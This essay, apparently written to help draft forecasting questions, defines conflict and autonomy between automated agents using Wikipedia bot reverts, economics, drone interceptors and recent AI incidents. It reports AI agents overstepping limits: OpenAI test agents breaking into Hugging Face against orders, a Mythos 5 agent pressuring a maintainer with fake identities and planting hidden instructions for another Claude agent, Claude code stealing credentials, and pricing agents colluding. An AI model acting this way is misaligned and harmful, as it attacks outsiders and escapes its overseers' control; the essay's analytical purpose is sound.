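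So a question about whether both sides used AI would resolve Yes. The public evidence isn't enough for a Yes on whether one AI agent acted against another, because alerting a person is a weak form of action and analyzing the logs afterwards is hardly action.

Conflict within the attacking group is a better candidate. In one message in OpenAI's August account, an agent complained that other agents' traffic was blocking a queue and that they had ignored requests to pause. Some agents declined to join the attack, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Michael Morris (2026) adds in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that impersonators posted false messages and that the agents responded by creating identity badges.

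Agents that destroy something to stop other agents' work are in conflict by most ordinary standards. But OpenAI built and ran all of them, and the public has only a few quoted lines as evidence. That evidence also came late. In an essay dated August 26, Anderson wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group, and OpenAI published its account of the obstruction the same day.

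A question about this event could have had several different answers, depending on when in the summer it was resolved. The public learned on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, on July 21 whose agent it was, and on August 26 that some of the agents had worked against others. The last fact emerged 44 days after the intrusion ended, even though OpenAI was unusually open by then.

### Other tests that reached real targets

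Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on July 30 that one of the affected systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs software packages to scan them for malware. It installed one containing Claude's code, which then stole credentials. The AI agent and the automated scanner had opposed purposes, since the scanner existed to catch packages like that one. But Axios concluded that the models were still trying to complete their assigned tests, so it would be a stretch to say that the agent was fighting the scanner.

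The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious sequence, between July 25 and 28, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI also can't say when the agent treated the targets as real in its reasoning and when it treated them as part of the exercise.

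That account describes an AI acting against people, but SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who warned the maintainer about the code, had used Claude to help examine it. The agent had also hidden instructions in a report to another of the maintainer's projects to try to manipulate the maintainer's own Claude coding agent.

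Neither detail makes this a clear clash between agents. Demir was in charge of the examination and used Claude as a tool, as one would use a virus scanner. The hidden instructions were one AI's attempt to get another to switch sides, but there is no evidence that the second AI acted on them or resisted them. A forecasting question would therefore include this episode only if it counts attempts without requiring a response from the other side.

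Newer reports have mostly been about apparent cooperation between agents rather than conflict. Morris wrote on October 2 that revelations about groups of agents seeming to act together had appeared every week since July. Anderson likewise reads the OpenAI and AISI incidents mainly as unsanctioned cooperation. Collusion is not in itself conflict, so a forecaster who counted every alarming headline about several agents would overestimate how often they clash.

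The table lists the main cases with an AI agent on one side and another AI or automated system on the other.

| Case | Two sides | Setting | Consequence | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival migration agents, published August 2026 | Copies of one Claude model with incompatible orders | Experiment | Sabotage and lockouts on test machines | Anthropic, which built the models and ran the test |
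| Agents of Chaos, February 2026 | Six OpenClaw agents, mostly prompted by people | Laboratory study | Unsafe practices and libelous claims spread between agents | Shapira and colleagues, with published logs |
| hackerbot-claw and ambient-code, February 2026 | Self-described AI agent; Claude reviewer | Live repository | Reviewer refused twice; no damage | Sharma, from public logs |
| hackerbot-claw and Datadog, February 2026 | Self-described AI agent; AI code reviewer and Claude sorter | Live repositories | Attacker's code ran once; one harmless addition | Hamsen and colleagues, who work for the target |
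| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents; Hugging Face's AI monitoring and staff | Test that reached a live company | Stolen credentials and limited private data | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR |
| Obstruction among OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Agents in the attack; agents opposed to it | Same test | Some agents acted to stop data transfers; extent unknown | OpenAI, in quoted excerpts |
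| Malware scanner, reported July 2026 | Claude model under test; a security company's scanner | Test that reached a live company | Stolen credentials | Axios |
| Mythos 5 and an open-source project, July 2026 | Mythos 5 agent; a maintainer's Claude agent as intended target, and a student using Claude | Test with open internet access | Code refused; no harm found | AISI and SC Media |

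## Deciding what counts as a conflict

Researchers have already argued at length about when Wikipedia's bots, which volunteers run to do repetitive editing, are fighting each other. Wikipedia records every edit and the account that made it, so both sides could agree on what the bots had done, but they still disagreed about how much of it was conflict.

### Bots that undo each other's edits

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They measured disagreement by counting reverts, which undo someone else's edits by restoring an earlier version of an article. After checking thousands of suspected bot accounts, they identified 1,549 bots and linked each to its owner.

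Over ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans three times. Portuguese bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots and German bots 24. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. But bots edit far more than people do, so these totals make them look more prone to conflict than they are. On English Wikipedia, reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of bots' edits, while reverts of other people made up about 8% of people's edits.

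Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that these reverts were fights. Their opening example is Addbot, which removed 146,614 links between language editions that other bots had added, in 20 days in March 2013. A new central database had made the links redundant, and the committee that approves bots had agreed to the operator's proposal to remove them. A simple count of reverts would make this cleanup the largest bot war ever recorded.

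Geiger and Halfaker collected every revert of one bot by another in seven language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016. They found 924,945, including 561,936 in articles. Half of the article reverts undid an edit at least 62 days old, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on that article. The researchers then read the histories of individual cases, including the bots' applications for approval and the discussions between their owners. They used these cases to write over 60 text patterns that sorted the rest by the short summaries bots leave with their edits, and they checked random samples by hand.

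Routine maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the article reverts. Bots were either working on links between language editions or repairing redirects, the pages that send a reader from one title to another. For example, when someone renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, a bot called Xqbot updated an old redirect to match. Months later, someone else changed the name back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the earlier text, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot. Both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article.

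Geiger and Halfaker put real conflict at no more than 4% of article reverts, and at about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts, on their best estimate. Two of these fights are good test cases. FrescoBot shortened links that Mathbot had written in a needlessly long form, and Mathbot's next daily update put the long form back. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. The developers agreed completely about what both bots should do. (CyberBot II's edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources" while it was deleting them, so a system's own description of its actions isn't enough evidence either.)

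The second study doesn't entirely refute the first. About two in five of its reverts in English articles date from 2013, the year of the link cleanup. Tsvetkova and colleagues studied an earlier period, when the share of real fights may have been higher. But they also traced most of the disagreement they found to bots that handle links between languages, and thought it had probably ended with the new database. Geiger and Halfaker have the better evidence on the main point, that most of these reverts were maintenance, because they looked at what the bots were doing.

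So a visible sign of interference, such as a revert, is not enough to establish a conflict. The same archive contains 561,936 conflicts if every revert counts as one, but about 3,000 on the narrower estimate. A forecaster who used the first number as the base rate for the narrower kind of conflict would overestimate it by a factor of nearly 190.

Filtering reverts more carefully only partly solves the problem. Geiger and Halfaker also looked at reverts that were made within 180 days and belonged to a series between the same two bots on the same page. About 30,600 reverts met both conditions, and roughly nine-tenths of them were still maintenance. They found no general way to identify conflict from the edit records alone, so a resolver will usually need an account from somebody who knows what the systems were for.

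### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents go wrong. Miscoordination is when agents with the same objective fail to work together. Conflict is when agents with different objectives fail to cooperate even though cooperation would have helped them. Collusion is when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as sellers do when they fix prices.

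One exact definition of conflict comes from economics. It covers any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' interests partly overlap. An outcome is on the frontier if no agent can do better without another doing worse.

Suppose two delivery agents share a loading bay. If they take turns, each completes five deliveries a day. If each blocks the other, each completes one. If one blocks and the other gives way, the blocker completes seven and the other none. The standoff at one delivery each is a conflict under this definition, because taking turns would be better for both. The seven-to-nothing outcome is not, because any change would leave the blocker with at least two fewer deliveries. The definition therefore excludes the outcome that many people would consider the most hostile of the three.

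The definition also includes a lot that few people would call a clash. Hammond and colleagues count the depletion of a shared resource as conflict, and they cite simulations in which AI models fished a common lake or grazed a common pasture. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs, and it could collapse without any agent attacking another. Hammond and colleagues chose a broad definition because they were mapping risks, and they acknowledge that other people use the word more narrowly. A resolver would struggle to apply their definition, because locating the Pareto frontier requires knowing what each side wanted and every alternative it had.

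The three-way split is more useful than the definition because many cases that look like fights from outside are miscoordination. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, two models were both trying to let emergency vehicles through. One had learned to pull right, as American drivers do, and the other had learned an Indian convention of pulling left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while two models without this training failed in two.

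Collusion needs a separate question, as a pricing experiment by Anthropic shows. Three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded after the researchers removed all direct communication, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

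These agents had opposed interests, since a sale for one was a lost sale for another, and in a real market their behavior would have cost buyers money. A question about whether agents with competing goals will cause harm by interacting could therefore resolve Yes because of a price-fixing ring, even though colluding is close to the opposite of fighting. Matching prices are also as ambiguous as a Wikipedia revert, because sellers in a price war end up charging the same amount too. A resolver has to compare the prices with the sellers' costs or find evidence of an agreement to tell collusion from a price war.

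Evidence of collusion differs from evidence of conflict. Hammond and colleagues report that when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, their margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% where two sellers shared the market. A question on collusion could use figures like these, but it would still have to define which cooperation is objectionable. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

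Collusion shouldn't disqualify an episode either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were cooperating with each other against orders, but they were also attacking another company's systems. The criteria should say that cooperation between agents doesn't count as a conflict by itself, but any action they take against another system does.

### Goals, hostility and harm

A question writer could identify conflicts by the systems' goals, by what they did to each other, or by the damage, but each criterion works badly alone.

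The test closest to the ordinary meaning of conflict is whether the agents have opposed goals. The evidence for a simple bot's goals is its code, but for an AI agent it is the agent's instructions and perhaps its written reasoning, which the deployer usually keeps private. The test is far too broad. Hammond and colleagues observe that virtually all strategic interactions of interest involve partly competing interests, so every auction with two automated bidders would qualify. The test also misses some real conflicts. CyberBot II and AnomieBOT had compatible goals, but a bug set them against each other.

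A test for hostile action depends on what the systems did, which the resolver can often check in logs, rather than on their goals. But "hostile" is ambiguous. If it requires an intention to harm the other side, the resolver must still interpret private reasoning, and simple bots could never qualify. If it only means interference, Addbot's cleanup counts as 146,614 hostile actions. Even this broader definition misses agents that obstruct each other without acting on each other directly. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Other people's assistants would find no free tables, even though the first assistant did nothing to them directly.

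Harm leaves the best public evidence: company accounts, court filings and reports of outages. But harm alone doesn't identify the cause, so a test based on it would also count accidents, price-fixing and one firm's broken software. It would also miss every attack that a good defense stopped, including hackerbot-claw's attempts to take over a Claude reviewer. As defenses improve, a harm-based count could fall while the number of conflicts rises.

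### A working test

A better test combines the observable parts of all three. An episode counts as a conflict if public evidence shows that:

1. Two automated systems were working under separate instructions or for separate deployers.
2. At least one of them blocked, undid, disabled or damaged the other's work by acting on that system or on its files, accounts, messages or orders.
3. The other system responded to that action, or its deployer or somebody relying on it suffered a loss.

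The first condition is a proxy for opposed goals. Instructions are separate if each system had its own assignment and finishing one would not have finished the other. The three agents told to rewrite one program in three languages meet this condition, but a team of agents dividing up a single job does not. A resolver can check this from a description of the task, without knowing any agent's goals. Separate deployers are even easier to establish, because companies will usually say whose software it was even when they won't publish its instructions.

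The second condition excludes ordinary competition. A seller who charges less may take another's customers, but does nothing to the other's system. The condition therefore excludes the Amazon price spiral, the trading programs in the 2010 crash and the restaurant assistant, though the assistant would qualify if it started cancelling other people's reservations. Counting the Amazon case would mean counting every pair of programs that react to each other's prices, probably millions of them, though some readers will want it included because its two programs escalated in response to each other.

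The third condition is meant to exclude maintenance. Addbot meets the first two, but nobody lost anything when the redundant links disappeared, and the affected bots did not try to restore them. "Responded" has to mean responding to the other system's action, because redirect bots can revert each other for years while each is reacting only to a person who has renamed an article. Geiger and Halfaker also describe a notice that one bot adds to the top of a locked page and another removes when the lock expires. The fine print should therefore add that removing something obsolete, or something both deployers wanted removed, does not count as undoing the other system's work.

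Mathbot and FrescoBot pass the test because they had different owners, each undid the other's edits, and each put its own version back. CyberBot II and AnomieBOT also pass, although one of them was malfunctioning. The test doesn't depend on why a system interfered, because the reason is often unavailable and is sometimes a bug. A writer can exclude bugs, but then the question can't resolve until the developer publishes a diagnosis.

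The test counts a two-year squabble about link formatting as a conflict because it sets no minimum for importance. It is better to set that minimum with a separate threshold for money, duration or people affected, which a writer can change without changing the definition. The test also leaves out attacks that an agent plans but never carries out, and attacks that fail without provoking a reaction. Both are worth knowing about, but outsiders would rarely learn of them.

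### Rulings on the hard cases

Some episodes pass the test but should not count, and some borderline ones each need a sentence in the question's fine print.

Forecasting questions should exclude organized contests, such as the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page describes how seven automated systems defended their own machines and looked for flaws in the others' on a purpose-built network with no outside connection. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

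The tournament arguably meets every condition, since the systems had separate owners, attacked each other, and patched their software in response. But all the owners had agreed to this, and a question that counted such events would mostly measure whether anyone held a tournament that year. The exclusion should cover events where every affected deployer agreed beforehand to let the systems act against each other. If a contestant's system escaped and damaged an outsider's, the episode would count because the outsider had not agreed.

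Laboratory tests should not count if their effects stay inside the test environment. Researchers can produce as many conflicts as they like by writing contradictory instructions, and the number of these studies published each year depends on research budgets. Hammond and colleagues, for example, describe a study that put AI models in charge of eight simulated nations, in which all five models tested showed some form of escalation. Once a test affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part, it should count like any other incident. A writer interested in laboratory results can ask about them directly, for example by naming a benchmark and a score.

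An accidental collision is miscoordination, even if the vehicles belong to different companies and both need repairs. Hammond and colleagues use two autonomous cars on the same road as an example of nearly identical goals, because both would lose far more in a crash than either could gain by pushing ahead. The collision between the Waymo car and the delivery robot in the Los Angeles area doesn't count as a conflict. Contact alone shouldn't satisfy the second condition. The fine print could make an exception if a published investigation finds that one vehicle was deliberately obstructing the other. Such obstruction might happen if rival delivery robots began competing for the same curb.

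A conflict between copies of one model should count if the copies have separate instructions or deployers. Two businesses that rent the same model can want different things from it, and Anthropic's rival agents were copies of one another. Excluding shared models would also remove many real interactions between agents, since a few developers supply models to many companies, and would make the question harder to resolve, because a business may not disclose which model it uses.

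Copies that share an assignment often interfere with each other because they think alike. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build a game together, 18 of 30 gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Duplicate names are a nuisance in a shared code repository, but the agents weren't opposing each other.

Future training may blur this distinction. Anderson warns that if developers reward agents on a team according to how much each appears to have contributed, the agents may learn to claim credit for each other's work and hide their own from their teammates. Agents with the same assignment would then have a reason to fight. The working test would miss such fights, which seems acceptable for now because outsiders would struggle to distinguish them from clumsy teamwork.

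An AI attack stopped by an AI filter is probably the hardest case. Taken literally, the working test would include a spam filter that blocks a message from an automated sender, if the sender tries again. This must happen constantly, and it isn't what people mean by a conflict between agents. But a rule that excluded all filters would also exclude the Claude reviewer that refused hackerbot-claw's instructions.

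It seems to work to count an incident only if the attacker tried to take over or disable the defending system itself and the defender resisted. There should also be evidence of the attempt and of what each side did next. Routine blocking of spam would not count, because a spammer only wants its message to get past the filter, whereas hackerbot-claw tried to take control of the reviewer. An AI monitor that only alerts a person, as Hugging Face's did, would not count either, because it has not blocked anything. Planting instructions for AI reviewers is easy, so this rule will still include many small episodes, and a question about the first one would be nearly useless.

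Forecasting questions need to explicitly exclude drones that intercept other drones, because an interception could resolve a loosely worded question on its first day. In June 2026, 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026) reported that Ukrainian interceptors were shooting down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, with 95% of the process from launch to destruction automated. A month later, РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026) covered LITAVR, an interceptor that its developers present as fully autonomous. There is pressure to automate further because faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production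 after first kills* (2026).

Autonomous interceptors in Ukraine could produce dozens of qualifying events a month. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a total for all air defenses, including guns and missiles, with no separate figure for autonomous interceptors. If these interceptors accounted for just 1% of the total, they would have destroyed about 48 drones that month, or more than one a day. Each case would easily meet the working test, because the two deployers are at war, one machine destroys another, and the loss is obvious.

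Fights between military drones and interceptors are conflicts between automated systems by any reasonable definition. The only reason to exclude them is that someone asking whether companies' agents will start sabotaging each other would learn nothing from a Yes that came from the front line. The exclusion should cover physical weapons used in armed conflict but not everything a military does, since an army's AI agent that broke into a civilian company and fought the company's software would be very relevant. People who want to forecast the drone war can ask about it separately, using a count of interceptions and a source such as *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), which analyzed launches and shoot-downs over Ukraine in 2026. They would also have to decide whether an interceptor that is 95% automated counts as autonomous.

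## Deciding what counts as autonomous

A question about autonomous action depends on whether a person or a machine made a particular choice, such as selecting the target. A news report that describes a drone interceptor as 95% automated doesn't show this. The operator's 5% could be only launching the drone, which leaves the machine to select the target, or it could include picking the target and confirming the strike.

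The same agent can act with human approval in one step and without it in the next. Suppose that in the invented milk dispute, the supermarket's purchasing agent asks an employee before it cancels the dairy's first order, and the employee clicks "approve". The same agent, with no changes to its software, then cancels 39 more orders overnight without asking.

Real products vary just as much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The question "Is Claude Code autonomous?" therefore has no general answer. Anthropic treats autonomy as a result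 of the model's behavior, the product's design and how closely the user supervises, and "not a fixed property of a model or system."

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known scale today is SAE J3016, which grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

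An outsider can often apply the levels of driving automation, because manufacturers describe what their systems do and anyone can see an empty driver's seat. But a level describes how a feature is meant to work, not who was driving at a given moment. The owner of a Level 2 car may have been steering by hand when it crashed. The scale also depends on having one task and one driver, and a purchasing agent has no control equivalent to a steering wheel.

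Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps when asked.
2. Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
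4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential step.
5. Observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise affect what it does.

These levels suit office agents better than the driving levels do, but outsiders can't apply them. To grade an agent, Feng and colleagues would run it on a set of tasks without help, then add a little more human involvement each round until it succeeds, which requires access to the agent. They also propose that an independent body issue certificates, which an outsider could look up. But a certificate would state only the highest level at which an agent may operate, so an outsider couldn't tell from a Level 4 certificate whether the agent had asked permission for a particular action or taken it alone.

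The scale's definition of a user also includes other AI systems. If one Claude agent assigns tasks to several others and approves each step, those agents count as having a closely involved user even though no person is watching. A question that uses this scale should specify that the user must be a person.

The question should also name the scale it uses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these levels with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" therefore refers to the AI at Level 2 of the older scale but to the user at Level 3 of the newer one. *Defining AI Agents* also repeats a 2025 judgment that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. A resolver who accepted that judgment would have to answer No to any question requiring full autonomy, even one about the Hugging Face intrusion, which no human directed.

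Anthropic's 2026 measurements come closest to what a question writer needs because they cover individual actions. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from 1 to 10 on how independently the agent seemed to be operating. A low score meant that it seemed to be following explicit instructions. Retrieving patients' records for a user averaged 3.2, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7.

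To produce these scores, Claude read the instructions and conversation behind each call, which outsiders can't see. Even so, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades took place, link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, or see whether a person reviewed the result later. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but treats that as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If the developer can't be sure who was in charge of an action, a resolver with only press reports will often be unable to tell.

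### The AI Incident Database's rule for agents

The AI Incident Database has a rule that outsiders can apply, although it covers when to use the tag "AI agent systems" rather than what counts as autonomous. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use the tag when there is evidence that a system carried out several steps with real consequences, using tools or authority it had been given. Access to tools isn't enough, and neither is a company's description of its product as "agentic". Editors are supposed to describe the authority the system exercised, such as the authority to delete files, send messages or start transactions.

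This is a good rule for deciding whether something is an AI agent because it relies on what the system did, which public reports often describe. It excludes a chatbot that could have searched the web but didn't, and a simple program whose name overstates what it does. But it doesn't establish autonomy. An agent that deletes 1,000 files after a person has approved each deletion still qualifies as an AI agent. A question that requires an autonomous agent therefore needs a second condition about the person's role.

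### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The hackers persuaded Claude that they were testing defenses for legitimate security firms, and they broke into a handful of the targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits Claude with 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people with 10% to 20% of the total effort.

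People chose the targets and approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final selection of data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. In one of the full report's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator five to twenty minutes. People supplied at most about 14% of the working time in these examples, though they decided whether the attack went ahead.

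Anthropic based its estimate of 80% to 90% on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. (The announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it a day later.) Speed is good evidence that software was doing the work, but a simple script is fast too, so speed is poor evidence about who decided what the work should be.

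Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, qualified the claim in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people built the framework that ran the attacks, which was the hardest part, and that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude started testing them. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". According to the logs, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. An agent could have kept working through those breaks, so the campaign probably never ran for long without its operators.

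Outside critics mostly objected to the lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check and that the hackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. The off-the-shelf tools don't matter much here, since an agent can use ordinary tools autonomously. Jeremy Kirk, a cyber analyst, told Information Age he would like to hear from one of the 30 targets. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, made the more relevant objection that outsiders still didn't know how often humans had to intervene. Any ruling on whether the campaign was "mostly autonomous" depends on that number, and the only estimate comes from Anthropic, whose model the hackers used.

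Suppose a question had asked whether anyone would report a "mostly autonomous" AI cyberattack by the end of 2025. A resolver who went by the AI's share of the work would have answered Yes, but one who looked at who made the decisions would have answered No, because people had chosen whom to attack and when to escalate. A resolver who relied on the AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page would probably have answered Yes, since the incident's title includes "Autonomous Cyber Espionage" and the entry is tagged "AI agent systems". But the title also includes "Reportedly", and the database includes allegations, so a listing doesn't confirm them. Although the entry now has 34 reports attached, coverage of one company's disclosure adds little independent evidence.

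Disputes over what counts as autonomous will come up again. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working, in which people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group's workflow automatically rebuilt its hacking tools whenever a security product detected them, so a person may have chosen the victim but not the individual countermoves.

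### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social site for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as a sign of what agents do when left alone.

Evidence soon emerged that people were involved, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects several findings. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist.

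Owners can also steer agents without writing their posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which an owner sets an agent's beliefs, style and topics. Some owners leave their agents a lot of freedom, while others give precise directions. An owner who uses the file to instruct an agent to spread spam has decided what it will do, even if the owner isn't involved when it posts.

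Li tried to use the timing of the agents' posts to estimate how many were acting on their own. The software behind most of them, OpenClaw, wakes an agent on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments will make the intervals less even. Li measured how uneven the gaps between posts were with the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. The coefficient is about 0.2 for gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours and about 1.3 for gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, although the average gap is 4 hours in both cases.

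Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents that posted often enough over 14 days to classify, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Li could classify fewer than one in five of the 55,932 agents in the data, and the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% depending on which few days Li looked at. The classifications were not significantly related to promotional language in the posts or to the characteristics of the agents' owners. Li takes this to mean that each measure captures a different kind of human influence. That is possible, but it still leaves the classification without support from either promotional language or owner characteristics.

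That leaves a 44-hour shutdown as the main check, and Li gives two contradictory accounts of it. In one, human-influenced agents returned first because every agent needed its owner to log it in again. In the other, agents on a schedule returned first because they needed no manual setup. Li uses both to support the method.

The same statistic can support the opposite conclusion. *Form Without Function* (2026) applies it to 100 of the most active agents, counting comments as well as posts, and finds 99 of them irregular. But their median gaps were under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Because no person types that fast, *Form Without Function* treats the pattern as strong evidence of automation.

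Both readings could be correct, because an automated account isn't necessarily autonomous. A person can write a script that posts in rapid bursts, and the account will still be doing what its owner chose. Li found that four accounts had produced 32.4% of all comments, nearly all on February 5, and attributes the accounts to a bot farm. A regular posting rhythm is equally ambiguous, since an owner can schedule an advertisement to post every four hours.

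Other researchers made untested assumptions about the accounts. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) says most of the agents ran autonomously and only some received occasional human guidance, but gives no measurements to support this. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful, stating that nobody had checked whether all the accounts it studied were non-human.

Even a reliable estimate of the autonomous share wouldn't settle whether an AI or a person was responsible for a particular post. The earliest anti-human manifesto that Li found came from an account with a timing coefficient of 0.88, in the unclear range, so a resolver would learn almost nothing from the timing about who was responsible. This can matter to people with money at stake, since there has been a prediction market on a Moltbook lawsuit.

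### A test for a single action

The test for autonomy applies to the action that makes the episode a conflict, such as locking another system's account or cancelling its orders. The action counts as autonomous if no person chose or approved that specific action against the other system after the agent received its task.

Here, a person approves an action only if they see it proposed and agree to it. Switching on automatic approval for a whole session doesn't count, and neither does watching the logs without stepping in. A careless click does count, although Feng and colleagues point out that users may approve things without thinking, and that an agent that needs one easy approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. Without this rule, a resolver would have to judge how carefully an employee had read a pop-up window. In the milk dispute, the first cancellation fails the autonomy test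 and the other 39 pass.

The test splits the GTG-1002 campaign similarly. The break-ins fail the test because an operator approved the exploitation. In Anthropic's database example, Claude created a hidden account for later access, which passes because the operator's only recorded approval concerned which data to take. This seems right, so the criteria should name the action that matters rather than the whole campaign.

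A fixed pricing rule passes the test. The owners of the Amazon pricing bots chose the multipliers, but nobody chose or approved each day's price. Feng and colleagues similarly describe an agent that can only use a calculator but is highly autonomous because it runs all day unsupervised. It is simpler to deal with fixed rules separately than to say they fail the test because a seller who writes a rule has chosen every price that follows from it. That view is reasonable, but it leads to arguments about how much the seller foresaw.

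An agent that somebody has told to attack is harder to classify. If its owner orders it to delete a particular account at noon, the deletion isn't autonomous, because the owner chose it. If the owner only orders it to put a competitor's booking system out of service, the agent has to find its own method, so its specific actions count as autonomous. Many forecasters would still object that a person started the fight. Whether they are right depends on the question's purpose. Ordered attacks are relevant to someone who wants to know how well agents can fight, but not to a company worried that its agent will get into conflicts nobody wanted. For that company, the criteria should also require that no person had instructed the agent to attack or obstruct the other system.

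An agent that attacks in order to finish an ordinary task counts as autonomous with or without that addition. For example, nobody had told Anthropic's three rival agents to sabotage each other. Cases like this are probably what most people have in mind when they ask about conflicts between autonomous agents. Anderson expects that as training makes agents try harder to complete their tasks, smaller and smaller setup mistakes could cause such conflicts, even where the agents are supposed to cooperate.

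### Whether to require AI

Programs that follow fixed rules pass the autonomy test, so a question about AI needs a separate condition to exclude them. Without one, a conflict between two Wikipedia bots, such as FrescoBot and Mathbot, could resolve the question, because nobody chose their individual edits.

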